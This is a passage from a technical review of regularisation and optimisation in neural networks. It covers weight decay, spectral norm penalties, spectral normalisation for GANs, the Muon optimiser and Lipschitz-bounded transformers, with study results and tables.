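Weight decay can still improve test accuracy in such networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained two standard designs with batch normalisation and data augmentation. Under stochastic gradient descent, weight decay raised test accuracy by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points, more than the random-label study of 2016 found on CIFAR-10. For example, a 32-layer ResNet went from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100.

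They then ran two experiments to find the source of the gain. In the first, they applied decay to only some layers. Decay on the last layer made hardly any difference, although that layer was the only one without batch normalisation and so the one where decay could limit capacity. Decay on the other layers accounted for most of the gain.

In the second experiment, they trained a network without weight decay but rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in a run with decay. Rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, but it gives both runs the same effective learning rate. This removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer removed the rest.

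In networks with batch normalisation, weight decay improved generalisation by making the effective steps larger. Larger steps make the random variation between batches matter more, and this noise seems to steer training towards solutions that predict better. Zhang and colleagues' result does not cover every network, since decay also helped networks without batch normalisation, where it can directly affect the function the network computes.

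D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found more evidence that the final weight norm does not determine test error. They trained ResNets on small photographs with the same weight decay but different learning rates, then lowered the learning rate at the end. Several runs finished with the same weight norm and the same training loss but different test errors. The runs that started with a large learning rate had the lowest test errors.

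D'Angelo and colleagues start from Soudry and colleagues' result that, without decay, the weights can grow forever while the loss approaches zero. The noise in the updates then vanishes too. Weight decay stops the growth, so the loss levels off and the noise continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on how much the outputs change when the weights change. In their experiments, test error depended largely on the product $\eta\lambda$ and was lowest on one data set when $\eta\lambda$ was about 0.005.

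### Language models that see each text about once

Developers often train large language models for only about one pass through the data, so nearly every batch is new and there is little overfitting to prevent. They still use weight decay, usually with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. The usual decay coefficient is $\lambda=0.1$.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps on web text. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without weight decay, but decay lowered the final *training* loss. They then trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay, and the two loss curves coincided.

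This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the less precise 16-bit format that most developers use, the model without decay broke down partway through training. In a separate test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed, while decay kept training stable. Weight decay therefore helped these models by improving optimisation and numerical stability.

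*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits this account. At a fixed learning rate, most runs with a weight decay of 0.5 beat those with 0.1, except in the longest runs, on 16.8 billion tokens. Larger effective steps should help most when training is short.

The loss at the end of this first phase, called pretraining, may not be the right measure of success. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay, then trained them further on twelve tasks, such as mathematical and medical reasoning. For a model with a billion weights, pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay of 0.3 gave the best results on the reasoning tasks after further training.

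### Repeated data brings overfitting back

D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Later experiments with scarce data suggest that this conclusion is too broad, or at least show that weight decay can still help prevent overfitting.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on computation. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the data raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

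| Weights | Passes through the data | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

For the largest model, the best weight decay is about 30 times the usual value. At its learning rate of 0.001, decay removes 0.32% of the weights' size per step instead of the usual 0.01%. With these settings, larger models always had lower loss. This agrees with linear regression theory, in which the right penalty removes the peak of double descent.

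Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect across hundreds of models with up to a billion weights. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating the data adds

$$P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U}$$

to the loss that the same amount of fresh data would give. Here $N$ is the number of weights, $U$ the number of different tokens and $R$ the number of extra passes. The formula contains the ratio of weights to data, as Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb did in 1989, but the coefficient $P$ depends on weight decay. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%.

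Strong decay raised the loss at every computing budget when models saw each text only once. When models repeated a set of 250 million tokens, strong decay gave a lower loss than standard decay above roughly $3\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. At three times that budget, the best configuration predicted for strong decay had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for standard decay.

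These gains in generalisation need not come from a limit on capacity, since weight decay also changes the effective learning rate of these models.

### Penalising only the largest stretch

Weight decay penalises the squared Frobenius norm of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values, so it shrinks the matrix in every direction. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalised only the square of the largest singular value. They aimed to make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input while losing less information about the input than weight decay does.

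Computing exact singular values at every step would take too long, so they estimated the spectral norm by power iteration. It starts with a random vector $v$, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction $W$ stretches most, so the length of $Wv$ approaches the spectral norm.

For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, each round multiplies the ratio of the second coordinate to the first by $16/9$. If the coordinates start equal, the estimate is 3.54 at first, 3.78 after one round and 3.997 after five. In training, one round per step is enough, because the weights change little between steps and the next round can start from the previous $v$.

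The table gives test accuracy for four combinations of network and data set, with small and large batches.

| Network and data | Examples per batch | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
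| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

The spectral penalty beat weight decay in six of the eight comparisons, including all four with large batches, and gave a smaller generalisation gap in seven. These results are direct evidence of better generalisation, but they don't show that smaller capacity caused it. DenseNet contains batch normalisation, so the penalty may have worked partly by changing the effective learning rate.

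### Spectral normalisation for image generators

The same method of estimating the spectral norm became better known for stabilising image generators. In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator separates the two kinds of image perfectly, its gradient can become zero, and the generator then stops learning.

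Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm. With ReLU units, the discriminator's output then can't change by more than its input does, so it has a Lipschitz bound (a limit on the ratio of output change to input change) of 1.

Fixing the Frobenius norm instead would restrict the discriminator more. If a 2 × 2 matrix with Frobenius norm 1 preserves the length of inputs along one direction, it must map inputs along the perpendicular direction to zero. The identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1, preserves length in both directions. In the experiments, discriminators with spectral normalisation used more directions than those trained with weight normalisation, which fixes the length of each row of the weight matrix.

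Miyato and colleagues compared the generated images using the inception score, for which higher is better, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better.

| Method | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 6.68 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 53.1 |
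| Real images | 11.24 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

The orthonormal penalty, which pushes all singular values towards 1, did about as well as spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and better on STL-10. On ImageNet, it stalled early while spectral normalisation kept improving, and a network without normalisation collapsed at the start. Spectral normalisation also worked at high learning rates where the gradient penalty failed. On CIFAR-10, it took 10–20% longer than weight normalisation. Its benefits were stable training and better images, which are different from a smaller gap between training and test error.

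### Muon

Muon applies the spectral norm to the training steps instead of the weights. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to spectral descent methods that David Carlson and others published in 2015. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and others soon scaled it up to large language models.

Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further*, write out the algorithm. For each weight matrix, Muon does the following:

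1. It adds the new gradient $G$ to a fading sum of earlier ones, $B\leftarrow\mu B+G$.
2. It replaces $B$ with the nearest matrix $O$ whose columns (or rows, if there are fewer of them) have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
3. It subtracts $\eta O$ from the weights.

If $B=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $O=UV^\top$. This is the steepest step under the spectral norm. A step $D$ lowers the loss by about $\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top Dv_i$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the gradient's singular values and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its singular vectors. If $D$ has spectral norm at most 1, each factor $u_i^\top Dv_i$ is at most 1, and $D=UV^\top$ makes them all equal to 1.

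Suppose the gradient is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3. Among steps of spectral norm 1, Muon's step has entries 1 and 1 and lowers the loss by 7 units, while an ordinary gradient step has entries 1 and 0.75 and lowers it by 6.25. Among steps of Frobenius norm 1, the ordinary step lowers the loss by 5 units and Muon's by 4.95.

In practice, Muon pushes the singular values towards 1 with a polynomial that requires only matrix multiplications. This polynomial is faster than the simplest suitable one, $1.5x-0.5x^3$, which takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds.

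Muon's measured benefit is faster training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found this advantage over AdamW shrank from about 30% to 10% as models and data sets grew. Researchers also dispute whether the spectral norm explains the advantage. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) argues that updates with random or even inverted singular values work just as well. The margin theorems for Muon describe the classifier it approaches during training, so they don't settle why it trains faster.

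### Fixing the norm

Muon limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still add up to large weights. Adding weight decay bounds the spectral norm of the weights. If the norm is $s$, then after the next step it is at most $(1-\eta\lambda)s+\eta$, so it can't grow beyond $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda=0.1$ the limit is 10, which is a weak constraint on a deep network, since the product of the spectral norms of ten such layers could reach $10^{10}$.

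Wen and colleagues replaced weight decay with a fixed weight norm. If decay mainly controls how far the weights turn per step, we should be able to set that angle directly. Their method, Hyperball, gives every update the same Frobenius norm, applies it, and rescales the weight matrix to its starting Frobenius norm. In a network with normalisation layers, fixing the norm need not exclude any function, because trainable scale factors can compensate.

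For language models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. On a public speed benchmark, however, the two versions of Muon needed the same number of steps to reach almost the same loss. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes the spectral norm instead and reports a lower loss than Muon's. These gains are in optimisation, and they did not reduce accuracy.

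### Lipschitz bounds, robustness and lost accuracy

Limits on the weights restrict the function a network computes much more when there are no normalisation layers to undo their effect. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used such limits to control how much a network's output can change when its input changes.

Newhouse and colleagues first compared two small networks that were both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10. The one trained with Muon and a cap on the singular values had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. When the researchers altered 2,000 test images to mislead the networks, the Muon network stayed accurate under larger changes. The lower bound therefore came with greater robustness but no gain in accuracy on unaltered images.

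The bound alone would not prove robustness, because dividing the second network's outputs by 7,618.8 would lower its bound to 1 without changing any prediction. The capped network was less confident on unaltered images, but its confidence fell more slowly as the alterations grew.

Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from transformers, changed the attention and residual connections to limit their sensitivity, and capped a rescaled spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. The table gives results for models that have 145 million weights and predict the next token of internet text.

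| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard design | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Keeping the bound small enough to be meaningful reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the standard model required four times as much data and a bound too large to guarantee anything about altered inputs. The caps did stabilise training of the modified design, which broke down without them. They also kept the activations (the numbers passed between layers) small, which suggests that the network's real sensitivity is far below $10^{264}$.
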